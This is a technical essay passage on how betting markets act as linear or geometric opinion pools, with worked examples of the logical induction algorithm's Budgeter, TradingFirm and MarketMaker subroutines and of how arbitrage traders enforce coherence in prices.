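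| Betting rule | Price of heads, first toss | Price of heads after one heads |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility, equal tolerances | 29¢ | 29¢ |
| Relative risk aversion of 2 | 32¢ | 43¢ |
| Kelly (relative risk aversion of 1) | 35¢ | 53¢ |
| Relative risk aversion of ½ | 40¢ | 59¢ |
| Stake everything | 50¢ | 60¢ |

Every row has the same beliefs and requires purchases to equal sales. Only the bettors' demand differs, and it determines whether the market acts as a linear pool, a geometric pool or neither, and how fast influence moves to the bettor who was right. A researcher who wants a particular pool can therefore choose bettors whose demand produces it. Millin and colleagues mixed bettors with different levels of caution, which corresponds to no standard pool, and found that this did better than the standard mixtures on a variety of machine learning benchmarks.

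The market's rules can also change demand while the bettors' tastes stay the same. Airiau and colleagues consider a progressive tax on Kelly bettors' winnings. As the tax becomes heavier, the bettors' stakes shrink towards zero and become proportional to the gap in log-odds, much like an exponential bettor's order. The price is then above 50 cents exactly when the equally weighted geometric pool is above 50%.

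### Trading with an automated market maker

The markets so far need an auctioneer to find the balancing price. Many online prediction markets instead use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and changes it after each trade. The best-known design is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Robin Hanson introduced in 2003. A trader who moves the price from m to m′ receives b × ln(m′/m) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − m′)/(1 − m)) if it doesn't. If the amount is negative, the trader pays it to the market maker. The constant b sets how much money it takes to move the price.

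A trader who cares only about expected profit and has no budget limit moves the price all the way to their own probability. If the two experts each trade once, the final price is 10 or 60 cents, depending on who traded last. If they keep trading, the price bounces between their beliefs forever, as *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) points out.

Risk-averse traders move the price only part of the way to their own probability. Chakraborty and Das (2015) prove in *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents* that each new price is then a pool of the old price and the latest trader's probability. They call any rule a pool if it respects unanimity, stays between the inputs and moves in the same direction as each of them. With Hanson's design, the pool is geometric with a fixed weight if and only if the trader has exponential utility.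 The trader's probability then has weight t/(t + b) and the old price has the rest, where t is the trader's risk tolerance and b is the market's liquidity parameter.

They also found the one utility function that gives a linear pool with a fixed weight:

u(c) = ln(e^((c + B)/b) − 1)

Here c is the trader's profit and B is their budget, and the trader's weight is 1 − e^(−B/b). It is odd for a trader's utility function to contain the market maker's constant b, but Chakraborty and Das defend this on the ground that traders know the market's rules. When the trader's wealth is small compared with b, the function is close to the Kelly bettor's logarithmic utility, and their simulations suggest that Kelly bettors with small budgets produce roughly a linear pool in this market.

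The order of trading matters under either utility function. Suppose the market maker opens at 50%, b is $100, and each expert has a weight of one half. That weight corresponds to a risk tolerance of $100 under exponential utility and a budget of $69 under the other utility function.

| Order of trading | Geometric | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| 60% expert, then 10% expert | 50% → 55% → 27% | 50% → 55% → 32.5% |
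| 10% expert, then 60% expert | 50% → 25% → 41% | 50% → 30% → 45% |

The last trader has a weight of one half, and the first trader and the opening price have a quarter each. Chakraborty and Das consider the extra weight on later traders reasonable if information improves over time.

Yu and colleagues prove that if exponential traders can return as often as they like, the price converges to the same geometric pool regardless of the order of trading or how much money each trader has. The pool includes the market maker's opening price as an extra opinion with weight proportional to b. For the two experts, this gives 35.5% when b is $100, which is close to the linear pool only by coincidence. If b were $10, it would be 30%.

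*Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, 2014) explains why such traders eventually stop trading. An exponential trader who already holds tickets behaves exactly like one who holds none but has a more moderate belief. The first expert buys about 20 tickets, which moves the price from 50% to 55% and lowers their effective probability from 60% to 55%, so they have no reason to buy more until the price moves again.

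The order of trading affects the price when traders' bets depend on their wealth. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, two such traders with a relative risk aversion of 0.3 moved the price of an outcome to 44.5% if one went first and to 48% if the other did. This effect disappears as the number of traders grows.

### Learning the weights of a geometric pool

Under log loss, the geometric pool's loss is lower than the experts' average loss by the same amount whatever the outcome. For the two experts, that amount is 0.17 after either heads or tails. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, note that no other way of combining the forecasts guarantees a larger improvement over the average.

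*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* treats the experts as members of a single agent. It defines a member's utility for an outcome, meaning how much the member wants it, as the logarithm of the probability the member gives it. Adding up the members' utilities, with weights, then leads to a geometric pool without any market. The paper also examines whether every member can have higher expected utility when outcomes follow the pool's probabilities instead of the member's own. This is impossible with a linear pool, because the members' weighted gains never add up to more than zero. With a geometric pool, it is impossible when there are only two outcomes, such as heads and tails, but possible when there are three or more.

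Suppose two members both give "no rain" 90%, while one gives heavy rain 2% and light rain 8%, and the other does the reverse. The geometric pool raises "no rain" to about 92%, and both members gain because they both favour that outcome. The same effect counted against the geometric pool earlier, when a disagreement about the type of rain changed the chance of rain. That looks like a fault when the probabilities are forecasts, but if they are goals it looks like a useful compromise. The paper also proves that for some groups no choice of weights benefits everyone.

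None of this provides good weights, and exponential bettors never adjust theirs. One remedy is to set each bettor's risk tolerance to a fixed share of their wealth, say 10%. If the two experts start with $100 each, the opening price is still 29 cents. After one heads they have $109 and $91, and the price rises to 31.5 cents. This works while opinions are moderate, but someone who sells tickets on an event they consider nearly impossible can lose many times their wealth if it happens.

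Neyman and Roughgarden show that the difficulty also arises outside markets. Their forecaster must choose the weights of a geometric pool each round before seeing the experts' forecasts. Otherwise the forecaster could choose weights that produce almost any answer, including the linear pool. The forecaster aims to do nearly as well over T rounds as the best fixed weights would have done.

Against an adversary who controls everything, this can't be done. Suppose there are 100 rounds and the forecaster initially gives the first expert a weight of at least a half. The adversary has the first expert give probability e^(−100) to an event that then happens, and the second give it 50%. The geometric pool's penalty is then about 50 or more. The second expert is perfect in every later round, so the forecaster never makes up the loss. An equally weighted linear pool would have given the event at least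 25%, for a penalty of at most 1.4.

Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that the experts are calibrated, so that events to which an expert gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. The adversary can still choose how the experts' forecasts relate to one another, but can make an expert confidently wrong only as often as the forecast implies. After each round, Neyman and Roughgarden's algorithm moves the weights a small step in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Its expected regret grows no faster than √T × log T, so the average regret per round goes to zero. The linear pool is easier to tune, since Volodya Vovk and Chris Watkins showed in 1998 that its regret need only grow with log T, even if the experts are not calibrated.

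The two experts can't both be perfectly calibrated, since a coin can't land heads both 60% and 10% of the time. But the result still holds if no expert understates any outcome's probability by more than a constant factor, and forecasts as moderate as theirs meet that condition. Suppose the coin lands heads 35% of the time. A geometric pool gives exactly 35% when the first expert's weight is about 61%, and the algorithm's forecasts would do nearly as well on average. The Kelly market's price would move to 60 cents, because payouts shift money to the better bettor instead of toward the weights that give the best mixture.

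## One day of the logical induction algorithm, step by step

In almost every market so far, the price was the one at which the bettors' orders added up to zero. LIA, the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues use to prove that logical inductors exist, finds its prices in much the same way. But its orders come from every efficiently computable trader, and it differs in how much each order counts.

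Each day, before any prices exist, every trader supplies a rule that gives its order at every possible set of prices. LIA then runs three subroutines. Budgeter limits how much each trader can lose, TradingFirm combines the limited traders into a single large trader, and MarketMaker picks prices at which that large trader has almost nothing to gain. Because MarketMaker has the traders' rules, it can compute how they would respond to any prices before posting them, which no real market maker can do.

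### Budgeter

A trader exploits a market only if its possible losses have a limit, and many traders have no such limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that buys 10 shares while the price is low and sells them when it is high, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. It makes money on every round, but each round puts more at risk than the last, so it doesn't count as exploiting the market. No program could determine in advance, for every trader, whether its losses have a limit, so LIA imposes limits on all of them.

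Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and produces a copy of the trader that can never be more than b dollars down in any plausible world. Each day it compares two amounts in every plausible world W. The money left is b plus the value in W of all the trader's past trades. The risk is what the day's order would lose if W were the true world. Budgeter multiplies the whole order by

the smallest value, over all plausible worlds W, of 1 / max(1, risk in W / money left in W)

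If the risk never exceeds the money left, all these fractions equal 1 and the order goes through unchanged. Suppose instead that a trader with a $1 budget has already lost 80 cents on sentences that turned out false, so it has 20 cents left in every plausible world. If it orders one share of an unsettled sentence at 50 cents, it risks 50 cents in the worlds where that sentence is false. The factor is then 0.2/0.5, and Budgeter cuts the order to 40% of a share, which costs 20 cents.

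Budgeter also stops a copy from placing any more orders if the trader's position was ever worth −b or less in a world that was plausible that day. This test uses the trader's original orders, before any cuts. The trader in the example ordered a full share, so by its original orders it is $1.30 down in the worlds where the sentence is false. The cut order is therefore the copy's last. Even if the deductive process proves the sentence the next day, the copy can only hold its 0.4 shares.

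The same happens to the trader with the growing rounds. Suppose it buys one share a day at 40 cents and sells at 60, and its copy has a $10 budget. The first round earns $2, so the copy can afford to lose $12 on the second. It has spent that $12 after 30 of the planned 100 purchases, so Budgeter stops it and it never sells those 30 shares at 60 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Budgeter's copy of a trader places exactly the trader's orders if the trader's own position always stays above −b, meaning its losses never reach the budget. Budgeter is the only one of the three subroutines that uses the deductive process, so proofs affect LIA's prices only by changing how much Budgeter lets traders trade and by informing traders that check proofs themselves.

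### TradingFirm

TradingFirm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders, but no program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. The standard solution is to list every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, TradingFirm runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid trading rule in that time, the pair trades by that rule. Otherwise it makes no trades that day. The list therefore contains every efficiently computable trader and nothing else.

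The trader in position k joins on day k, so only two traders are active on day 2. For each trader, TradingFirm makes one copy with a budget of $1, another with a budget of $2, and so on through all the whole numbers, because a trader that exploits the market might need any finite budget to do it. The large trader's order is the weighted sum

Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × (the order of trader k's copy with budget b)

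TradingFirm can combine the infinitely many copies with a finite amount of work. It uses the traders' rules to compute a limit on how much any of them could have lost so far. All copies of a trader with budgets above that limit place the same orders, so TradingFirm can replace them with one copy that has their combined weight.

Each copy's weight, 2^(−k−b), is fixed from the start and depends only on the trader's place k in the list and the copy's budget b. Summed over b, the weights for trader k come to 2^(−k), so as long as none of its copies has run into its budget, together they act like the original trader with weight 2^(−k). That weight is 1/2 for the first trader, 1/4 for the second and about a thousandth for the tenth. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the order of the list open, so two people who both implement LIA faithfully may get different prices.

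The algorithm must apply budgets to the traders before adding them together. Suppose a trader with weight 1/2 gains a dollar a day on a market, while a trader with weight 1/4 loses three dollars a day. Their weighted total falls by 25 cents a day, so the combined trader doesn't exploit the market even though one of its members does. With budgets, all the copies of the losing trader together can never subtract more than 50 cents from the total. All the copies of all the traders can subtract at most $2, since the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over every k and b is 2.

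### MarketMaker

MarketMaker receives TradingFirm's combined rule and looks for prices at which that rule can't profit. To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a price-adjustment map. It takes any set of prices, works out what the large trader would order at them, and moves the price of each sentence:

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered at the old prices))

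The map raises the price if the large trader would buy and lowers it if the trader would sell, always keeping it between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, but the map only needs to have the right fixed points.

At a fixed point, the map leaves every price unchanged. For each sentence, this means the large trader orders nothing, wants to buy at a price of $1, or wants to sell at a price of zero. Buying at $1 can't make money even if the sentence is true, and selling at zero can't make money even if it is false. So the large trader's whole order can't make money in any world.

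The fixed point exists by Brouwer's theorem, since any continuous map from a cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, leaves at least one point in place. The prices of two sentences form a point in a square, and the prices of three form a point in a cube. Because prices are limited to between 0 and 1, the map never takes a point outside. For a single sentence, the theorem can be shown by plotting the new price against the old one. At an old price of 0 the curve can't be below the diagonal, where the two prices are equal, and at an old price of 1 it can't be above it. Since the curve has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

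This is why the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. Suppose a trader buys one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one whenever it is 50 cents or more. The map then sends every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to zero, so it has no fixed point. Garrabrant and colleagues show that such a trader could exploit the market on sentences that refer to their own price, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the trader has bought it. If not, it is false and the trader has sold it. Either way, the trader makes at least 50 cents on every such sentence. A trader whose orders vary continuously must order nothing at some price between one where it buys and one where it sells. For example, if it buys one share at 49 cents, sells one at 51 and changes its order linearly in between,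 the map has a fixed point at 50 cents, where the trader orders nothing.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't give its location, and the prices there may be irrational. MarketMaker therefore goes through all possible lists of rational prices one at a time. For each list, it computes the large trader's order and what that order would gain under every combination of "true" and "false" for the sentences involved, including contradictory combinations. It posts the first list at which the order gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in every combination. The gain varies continuously with the prices and is at most zero at the fixed point. Rational prices close enough to the fixed point always pass, so the search must end, although it can take extremely long.

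LIA gives a price of zero to any sentence that no active trader trades. On day 2, it may well price "1+1=2" at zero because neither of the first two traders has traded it.

### Day 2 with two traders

Suppose the first two traders on the list trade one unproven sentence. At a price of m, the first orders 0.6 − m shares and the second orders 0.1 − m, where a negative number means selling. We'll call them the 60-cent trader and the 10-cent trader, after the prices at which they stop trading. The numbers 0.6 and 0.1 are the two coin experts' probabilities, but LIA receives only the order rules, not the probabilities.

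No budget binds. The smallest budget is $1, and on day 2 neither trader can lose more than about 20 cents at any price. On day 1, when the 60-cent trader was alone in the market, it could have lost at most 9 cents. So the traders count with weights 1/2 and 1/4, and the large trader's order is

½(0.6 − m) + ¼(0.1 − m) = 0.325 − 0.75m

This is zero when m is about 0.433. That fixed point is a linear pool, the average of 60% and 10% with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. At 43.3 cents, the 60-cent trader buys a sixth of a share and the 10-cent trader sells a third of one. Multiplied by the traders' weights of 1/2 and 1/4, each trade comes to a twelfth of a share.

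If the price starts at 50 cents, repeating the price-adjustment map moves it to 45 cents, then to 43.75, and it quickly settles at the fixed point of 43.3 cents. If both traders ordered ten times as much, the fixed point would be the same, but the price would go from 50 cents to zero, then to $1, then back to zero, and so on forever. This possible failure is one reason to search for prices instead of repeating the map.

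The price that MarketMaker posts on day 2 could be quite different. The tolerance that day is 25 cents, and every price between about 7 and 83 cents meets it. If the search tried $0, $1 and 50 cents in that order, it would reject $0, because the large trader would gain 32.5 cents if the sentence were true, and $1, because the trader would gain 42.5 cents if the sentence were false. It would then post 50 cents, where the gain is at most 2.5 cents. The tolerance halves every day, so if the same two traders were still the only ones trading the sentence on day 10, the price would have to be between 43.1 and 43.6 cents.

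The pool also depends on how heavily each trader bets. Suppose the 10-cent trader orders 4(0.1 − m) shares, which still risks less than a dollar at any price. The total order is then zero at 26.7 cents. The traders' places in the list and the prices at which they stop trading are unchanged, but the 10-cent trader now has two-thirds of the weight in the pool instead of one-third. In general, if trader k orders aₖ(pₖ − m) shares and no budget binds, the fixed point is a linear pool of the numbers pₖ with weights proportional to 2^(−k) × aₖ, where the algorithm sets 2^(−k) and the trader chooses aₖ.

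Exponential bettors order in proportion to the gap between their own log-odds and the market price's log-odds, which makes the price a geometric pool. LIA's traders can't place exactly these orders because they can't use logarithms. They have to build their orders from prices and fractions using only addition, multiplication, maximums, and division by quantities that are at least 1. An exact log-odds order would also become infinite at prices of 0 and 1.

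They can come close, though. With u = 2m − 1, the expression 6u/(3 − u²) uses only permitted operations, since its denominator is always between 2 and 3. It is within 1% of the log-odds of m when m is between 25 and 75 cents, and about 7% off at 10 and 90 cents. The log-odds of 60% and 10% are about 0.405 and −2.197. Suppose the first trader orders a tenth of the gap between 0.405 and this expression, and the second orders a tenth of the gap between −2.197 and the expression. The factor of a tenth keeps the orders well within every budget. The total is zero at 38.6 cents, which is within a hundredth of a cent of the exact geometric pool of 60% and 10% with weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

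In LIA, a trader can veto a sentence as a forecaster can in a geometric pool, but the veto lasts only a day and the trader loses nearly all its future influence. Suppose the second trader is certain that the sentence is false and sells ten shares at any price. At a price of zero, it could lose a dollar on each share, so Budgeter cuts the copy with a $1 budget to one share, the copy with a $2 budget to two shares, and so on. After weighting, about half a share remains for sale, while the 60-cent trader's order is only 0.3 of a share. The combined order is therefore a sale at every price, and the fixed point is zero. But the second trader could now be $10 down, so all its copies with budgets up to $10 stop for good. The remaining copies have about a thousandth of the original weight. If no new trader trades on the sentence, its price the next day is about 60 cents.

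### Why no efficient trader exploits these prices

The proof that LIA is a logical inductor combines a limit on the large trader's gains with a limit on its losses. MarketMaker limits the gains to 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and so on, in any world, so the total gain never reaches $1. Budgeter limits the net loss to $2 in any plausible world.

Now suppose that some efficiently computable trader did exploit LIA's prices. It is somewhere on the list, say in position k. TradingFirm ignores its trades before day k, but these are finitely many and change its position by at most a fixed amount, so what remains still exploits the market. Its losses have a limit, so there is a whole number b such that it never falls as far as b dollars down. Its copy with budget b then places exactly its orders, and the large trader contains that copy with weight 2^(−k−b). All the other copies together can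 drag the total down by at most $2. In every plausible world, therefore,

large trader's gain ≥ 2^(−k−b) × (the copy's gain) − 2

If the copy's gain had no upper limit, the large trader's gain wouldn't have one either. But the large trader's gain is always less than $1, so no such trader exists.

The same inequality also limits how much a trader can win. A copy's gain stays below 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. The first trader on the list can take at most $12 from LIA if it never risks a whole dollar, while a trader in position 10 that needs a budget of $5 could take almost $100,000. Both sums are finite, which is all that the logical induction criterion requires. The Kelly market's regret bound grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of a bettor's starting share, whereas LIA's limit is proportional to the inverse of the copy's weight.

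### What a trader's money does

In LIA, a trader's money limits the size of its orders but never multiplies them. Informal accounts of logical induction often say instead that LIA weights its traders by their wealth, as a Kelly market does. This mistake is understandable, since Garrabrant and colleagues describe their method as "combining advice from an ensemble of experts".

Suppose four traders have 20 cents, 50 cents, $1 and $10 left, and each orders one share at 50 cents. Budgeter cuts the 20-cent trader's order to 0.4 shares and leaves the other three unchanged. The trader with $10 may have started with $1 and gained $9 through excellent predictions, but its order counts the same as if it had gained nothing. Four Kelly bettors with these amounts of money and the same opinion as each other would place orders in the ratio 2 : 5 : 10 : 100.

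The trader's gains raise the limit on what it can risk in a day. With $10 left, it could risk $10 instead of $1. But to use the higher limit, it has to follow a rule that bets more after it has won. Traders can do this because their rules may refer to all past prices and they can check the proofs they have time for. The list of all efficient traders includes many that reinvest their winnings, and their influence grows with their wealth because their own rules increase their bets. A trader that always orders 0.6 − m shares has the same influence after a thousand wins as after none.

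Losses do reduce a trader's weight. Each copy of a trader stops once the trader has been in danger of losing that copy's budget. The remaining copies have half the trader's original weight if its worst position was between $1 and $2 down, a quarter if it was between $2 and $3 down, and so on. Only the worst position counts, so a trader that was once $3 down and has since made $100 still has an eighth of its original weight.

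The comparison with a Kelly market assumes that the 60-cent trader and the 10-cent trader face a new sentence every day from day 2, and that the deductive process proves each sentence before the next one comes up. It also assumes that MarketMaker finds exact fixed points and that nobody else trades these sentences. The Kelly market has two bettors, who assign each sentence probabilities of 60% and 10% and start with two-thirds and one-third of the money, so both markets open at the same price.

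| Sentences proved so far | LIA's price for the next one | Kelly market's price for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.3¢ | 43.3¢ |
| 1 | 43.3¢ | 56.2¢ |
| 5 | 47.9¢ | 60.0¢ |
| 6 | 50.0¢ | 60.0¢ |
| 11 | 54.4¢ | 60.0¢ |

The 10-cent trader loses about 19 cents on each of the first five sentences, and LIA's price doesn't move in response. On the sixth, the copy of the trader with the smallest budget has less than 6 cents left, so Budgeter cuts its order to 28% of the original size and then stops it. The next copy stops on the eleventh sentence, when the trader's losses reach $2. The price moves towards 60 cents in steps, and only because Budgeter is stopping the 10-cent trader's copies.

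If the sentences then started to turn out false, the Kelly bettor at 10% would win money back and regain influence. The 10-cent trader in LIA would not get its stopped copies back. But the list also contains traders that follow the same rule and start only on day 20 or day 1,000. Their budgets are intact, though their weights are much smaller because they come later in the list.

*Market Logic I*, an online essay that sketches a variant of logical induction, gives the traders actual money. Each new trader starts with less than the one before, its wealth changes with the prices of its holdings, and the market maker rejects any order the trader can't afford. Anyone who sells a share must set aside a full dollar to cover it. The essay also lets a trader jump from buying to selling at one price, as long as it accepts any order in between at that price. Garrabrant and colleagues had suggested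 rules of this kind as a possible variation. Brouwer's theorem doesn't cover them, but Kakutani's generalization does, so the market maker can still find fixed points.

In the essay's example, Alice has 70 cents and wants to spend it all on an asset, while Bob has 30 cents and wants to bet it all against the asset. The market maker sets the price at 70 cents. Alice buys one share, and Bob sells one for 70 cents, which together with his 30 cents makes up the dollar he must set aside. However the price moves, one trader gains what the other loses, so the market maker risks nothing. The price equals Alice's share of the total money, as in the market of bettors who stake everything. If the price later falls to 50 cents, Bob gains 20 cents and Alice loses 20, leaving each with 50 cents for their next bet.

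## Removing contradictions with traders who hold no probabilities

The 60-cent and 10-cent traders each stop trading at a particular price, which we could read as the trader's opinion, but many of LIA's traders have no such price. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that compares a claim A with its double negation, "not not A". It buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other, and the number of shares equals the gap between the two prices.

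Suppose A costs 50 cents and "not not A" costs 30. The trader buys a fifth of a share of "not not A" for 6 cents and sells a fifth of a share of A for 10 cents. Plausible worlds respect the rules for "not" from the first day, so A and "not not A" are both true or both false in each one. Whatever the trader collects on the fifth it bought, it owes on the fifth it sold, so it keeps the 4 cents. If the gap lasted forever, the trader would make 4 cents a day at no risk and so exploit the market. This is called arbitrage, and the trader can do it without a view on whether A is true or any idea what A is about.

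Suppose such an arbitrage trader is second on LIA's list, behind the 60-cent trader, which trades only A. Without the arbitrage trader, no one trades "not not A" and LIA prices it at zero. With it, the orders for "not not A" balance only when A and "not not A" have the same price, and the orders for A then balance only at 60 cents. Both sentences are therefore priced at 60 cents, although the arbitrage trader holds no probabilities and the 60-cent trader never trades "not not A".

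The correction takes longer if the other traders disagree. Suppose the 60-cent trader is first on the list and trades A, the 10-cent trader is second and trades "not not A", and the arbitrage trader is third. With exact fixed points, A costs 53 cents and "not not A" costs 24, so the gap is 29 cents instead of 50. The arbitrage trader makes about 8 cents a day, which the other two lose between them. If A stays undecided, Budgeter stops the 10-cent trader's $1 copy after ten days, which narrows the gap to 22 cents. Budgeter never cuts the arbitrage trader's orders, because that trader never has anything at risk. The other two keep losing copies, and the gap keeps closing.

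Another trader looks for a claim and its negation that together cost less than a dollar. If each costs 40 cents, the trader buys one share of each for 80 cents. Exactly one of them is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth a dollar.

This works only because the theory values shares by plausible worlds. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) considers a market that instead pays out when somebody proves a sentence, and notes that its prices would be probabilities of being provable. If neither A nor its negation has a proof, neither share would ever pay, and the trader who bought both would lose 80 cents. With plausible worlds, the two prices should add up to a dollar even if nobody can ever settle A.

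Garrabrant and colleagues consider traders like these one of the main differences between their method and others that combine experts. Usually every expert makes forecasts, and a master algorithm mixes them, giving more weight to experts that have been accurate. In logical induction the master algorithm still makes forecasts, but the traders don't have to. They look at the combined prices and try to profit from any flaws they find. Garrabrant and colleagues call this principle "keep the experts small". Each trader can watch for one simple pattern, and the market can satisfy many patterns at once.

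If LIA is connected to a theorem prover, it receives only a stream of statements like "number 92305 or number 19666 is true", where the numbers stand for sentences.

Linear pooling requires much more of its experts than the market requires of its traders. *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* lists two requirements for linear pooling, that each expert's forecasts are coherent and that each expert answers every question. The arbitrage trader doesn't meet the second requirement because it gives no forecasts.

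### Coherence in the limit

The same kind of trade explains why a logical inductor's prices become coherent. The proof first shows that the price of each sentence converges. Suppose some price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 infinitely often. A trader could start buying at 45 cents, hold one full share by 40, start selling at 55 and hold none by 60. Each swing would earn it at least 10 cents. Because it never holds more than one share, it can never be down more than 50 cents, unlike the trader that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000. It would therefore exploit the market, so a logical inductor's prices can't keep swinging like this.

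The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that three conditions are enough to make the limiting prices a probability distribution over all the worlds consistent with the axioms:

- Every provable sentence has a price of $1.
- Every refutable sentence has a price of zero.
- If A and B provably can't both be true, the price of "A or B" is the price of A plus the price of B.

Garrabrant and colleagues give a trader that would exploit any violation. For the first two conditions, a trader could buy a share of an underpriced theorem every day, such as "1+1=2" at 50 cents, or sell a share of an overpriced refutable sentence. For the third condition, suppose the prices of A, B and "A or B" settled at 30, 40 and 60 cents. Selling a share of A and a share of B brings in 70 cents, and buying a share of "A or B" costs 60. Once the deductive process has ruled out A and B both being true, the shares' payoffs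 cancel in every plausible world and the trader keeps 10 cents. If "A or B" were too expensive, the reverse trade would work.

These traders must wait until the prices have nearly settled and the proof has arrived, and nobody can say in general when that will be. Nobody needs to know, because a trader's program can specify its starting day, and LIA's list of traders includes a program for every possible starting day. If the prices violated a condition in the limit, some of those programs would start late enough to exploit the market.

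Limit coherence also covers sentences that the axioms never settle. If A provably implies B, the limiting price of B is at least as high as that of A, even if neither has a proof. But limit coherence is a weak guarantee by itself, and an algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 already had it. A reasoner could give 100% to both "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" until the program finished, and still be coherent in the limit. No computable function can give a deadline by which the price of each theorem will be close to $1, because a program could use the deadlines to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible.

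### Claims that exclude one another

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a further result about prices long before the proofs arrive. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but have a running time that grows very fast with its input. For each input n, there are three claims about the output, and exactly one is true. The claims are quick to write down, but the deductive process may not rule out the other combinations of truth values until long after day n. The theorem is that the sum of the three prices for input n on day n converges to $1 as n grows. It holds for any number of claims, as long as a program can generate them in polynomial time and exactly one in each group is provably true.

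Suppose the sums kept returning to $1.15 or more. A trader could sell one share of each claim for a total of $1.15. Until the proof arrives, there may be plausible worlds in which all three claims are true, where the trader would owe $3 and lose $1.85. Once the deductive process establishes that exactly one claim is true, the trader owes $1 in every plausible world and has made 15 cents. It then looks for the next overpriced group. Its possible losses are limited because it has only one group outstanding at a time. It may wait a very long time between trades, but if it finds overpriced groups infinitely often, its gains have no limit. If the sums were too low, it would buy all three claims instead.

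This trader makes money without predicting any outputs. The same approach works for any linear relation between claims that a program can generate in polynomial time. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, exactly three claims in every group of seven are true, and it is hard to tell which. The seven prices eventually add up to about $3. If a proof then refutes one of the claims, its price drops to zero and the other six prices must rise by the same total amount.

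The guarantee does not constrain prices on any particular day. If every price in a logical inductor were set to zero on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor, because the traders can win only a finite amount from one bad day.

### What pooling does to coherence

A linear pool keeps any coherence its inputs share. If each expert's probabilities for three exclusive outcomes add up to 100%, so do their weighted averages. The same is true of every linear relation that all the experts' probabilities satisfy.

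Linear pooling does not correct incoherence. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines two flu experts, Amira and Benito, who are asked whether the next pandemic will come in 2019. Amira gives 50% to yes and 10% to no. Benito gives 20% to yes and 60% to no. With a weight of 0.4 on Amira, the linear pool gives 32% to yes and 40% to no. These add up to 72%, the weighted average of Amira's total of 60% and Benito's of 80%. Errors in opposite directions might happen to cancel out, but the pool has no step that detects or corrects them.

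Giving experts more weight on the subjects they know best can introduce incoherence, because, as Dietrich and List warn, a linear pool may stop being a probability function if the weights differ between events. Suppose one expert gives three exclusive outcomes 50%, 25% and 25%, while another gives them 25%, 50% and 25%. If we rely only on the first expert for the first outcome and only on the second expert for the second, we get 50%, 50% and 25%, which add up to 125%. Traders in LIA also specialise routinely, but when the three shares together cost more than a dollar, a trader can profit by selling all three.

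The geometric pool behaves differently because it rescales. If we pool the same two experts one claim at a time, each claim against its negation, with equal weights, the first two outcomes get 36.6% each and the third gets 25%. The total is 98.2%, although both experts were coherent. If we instead pool all three outcomes together and rescale once, we get 36.9%, 36.9% and 26.1%, which sum to 100% apart from rounding.

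Rescaling can also repair incoherent inputs. For Amira and Benito, the rescaled geometric pool gives 49.6% to yes and 50.4% to no. But rescaling requires knowing which claims exclude one another and together cover every possibility. This is obvious for "yes" and "no", but for sentences of arithmetic it is much of what the reasoner is trying to find out, and pooling provides no way to learn it.

One could also correct the figures separately from pooling them. Pettigrew compares two ways of finding the coherent probabilities closest to an incoherent set. Minimizing squared distance adds the same amount to each probability, which turns Amira's 50% and 10% into 70% and 30%. Minimizing a version of relative entropy multiplies them by the same factor, which gives 83% and 17%. With squared distance, correcting the experts and then pooling linearly gives 46% for yes, and so does pooling first. With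 relative entropy, the two orders give 48% and 44%. Pettigrew proves that, among a broad family of distance measures, squared distance is the only one for which the order makes no difference to linear pooling, and this version of relative entropy is the only one for which it makes no difference to geometric pooling.

The trader that buys a claim and its negation resembles the squared-distance correction, because it orders the same number of shares of each, which pushes both prices up equally. But it doesn't single out one coherent pair of prices, because it stops buying whenever the two add up to a dollar, whether they are 46 and 54 cents or 10 and 90.

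### Working back from bets to beliefs

One might object that every trader has beliefs, which we could recover from its bets and then average. There is a standard way to recover them when the prices are coherent. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) proposes testing a probability distribution by betting against it at the prices it implies. The bettor starts with $1 and can't go into debt. Multiplying the price of each possible outcome by the wealth the bettor would have if it happened gives numbers that are never negative and add up to 1. These numbers therefore form a probability distribution, called the alternative implied by the bet.

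The distribution is called an alternative because a Kelly bettor who believed it would make the same bet. In the Kelly market, a bettor's wealth after each outcome was their probability for it divided by the market's, so multiplying that wealth by the market's probability gives back the bettor's. But the actual bettor may have had no distribution in mind.

Suppose a trader with $1 always buys half a share of a sentence. If a share costs 35 cents, the trader pays 17.5 cents and ends up with $1.325 if the sentence is true and $0.825 if it is false. Its implied probability is 0.35 × 1.325, or about 46%. If a share costs 50 cents, its implied probability is 62.5%.

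| Price | Implied by always buying half a share | Implied by the 60-cent trader |
|---|---|---|
| 20¢ | 28% | 26% |
| 35¢ | 46% | 41% |
| 50¢ | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| 60¢ | 72% | 60% |
| 90¢ | 94.5% | 87% |

These figures assume that each trader has $1, and they change with wealth. If the first trader wins and still buys only half a share at 35 cents, its implied probability falls from 46% to 44%.

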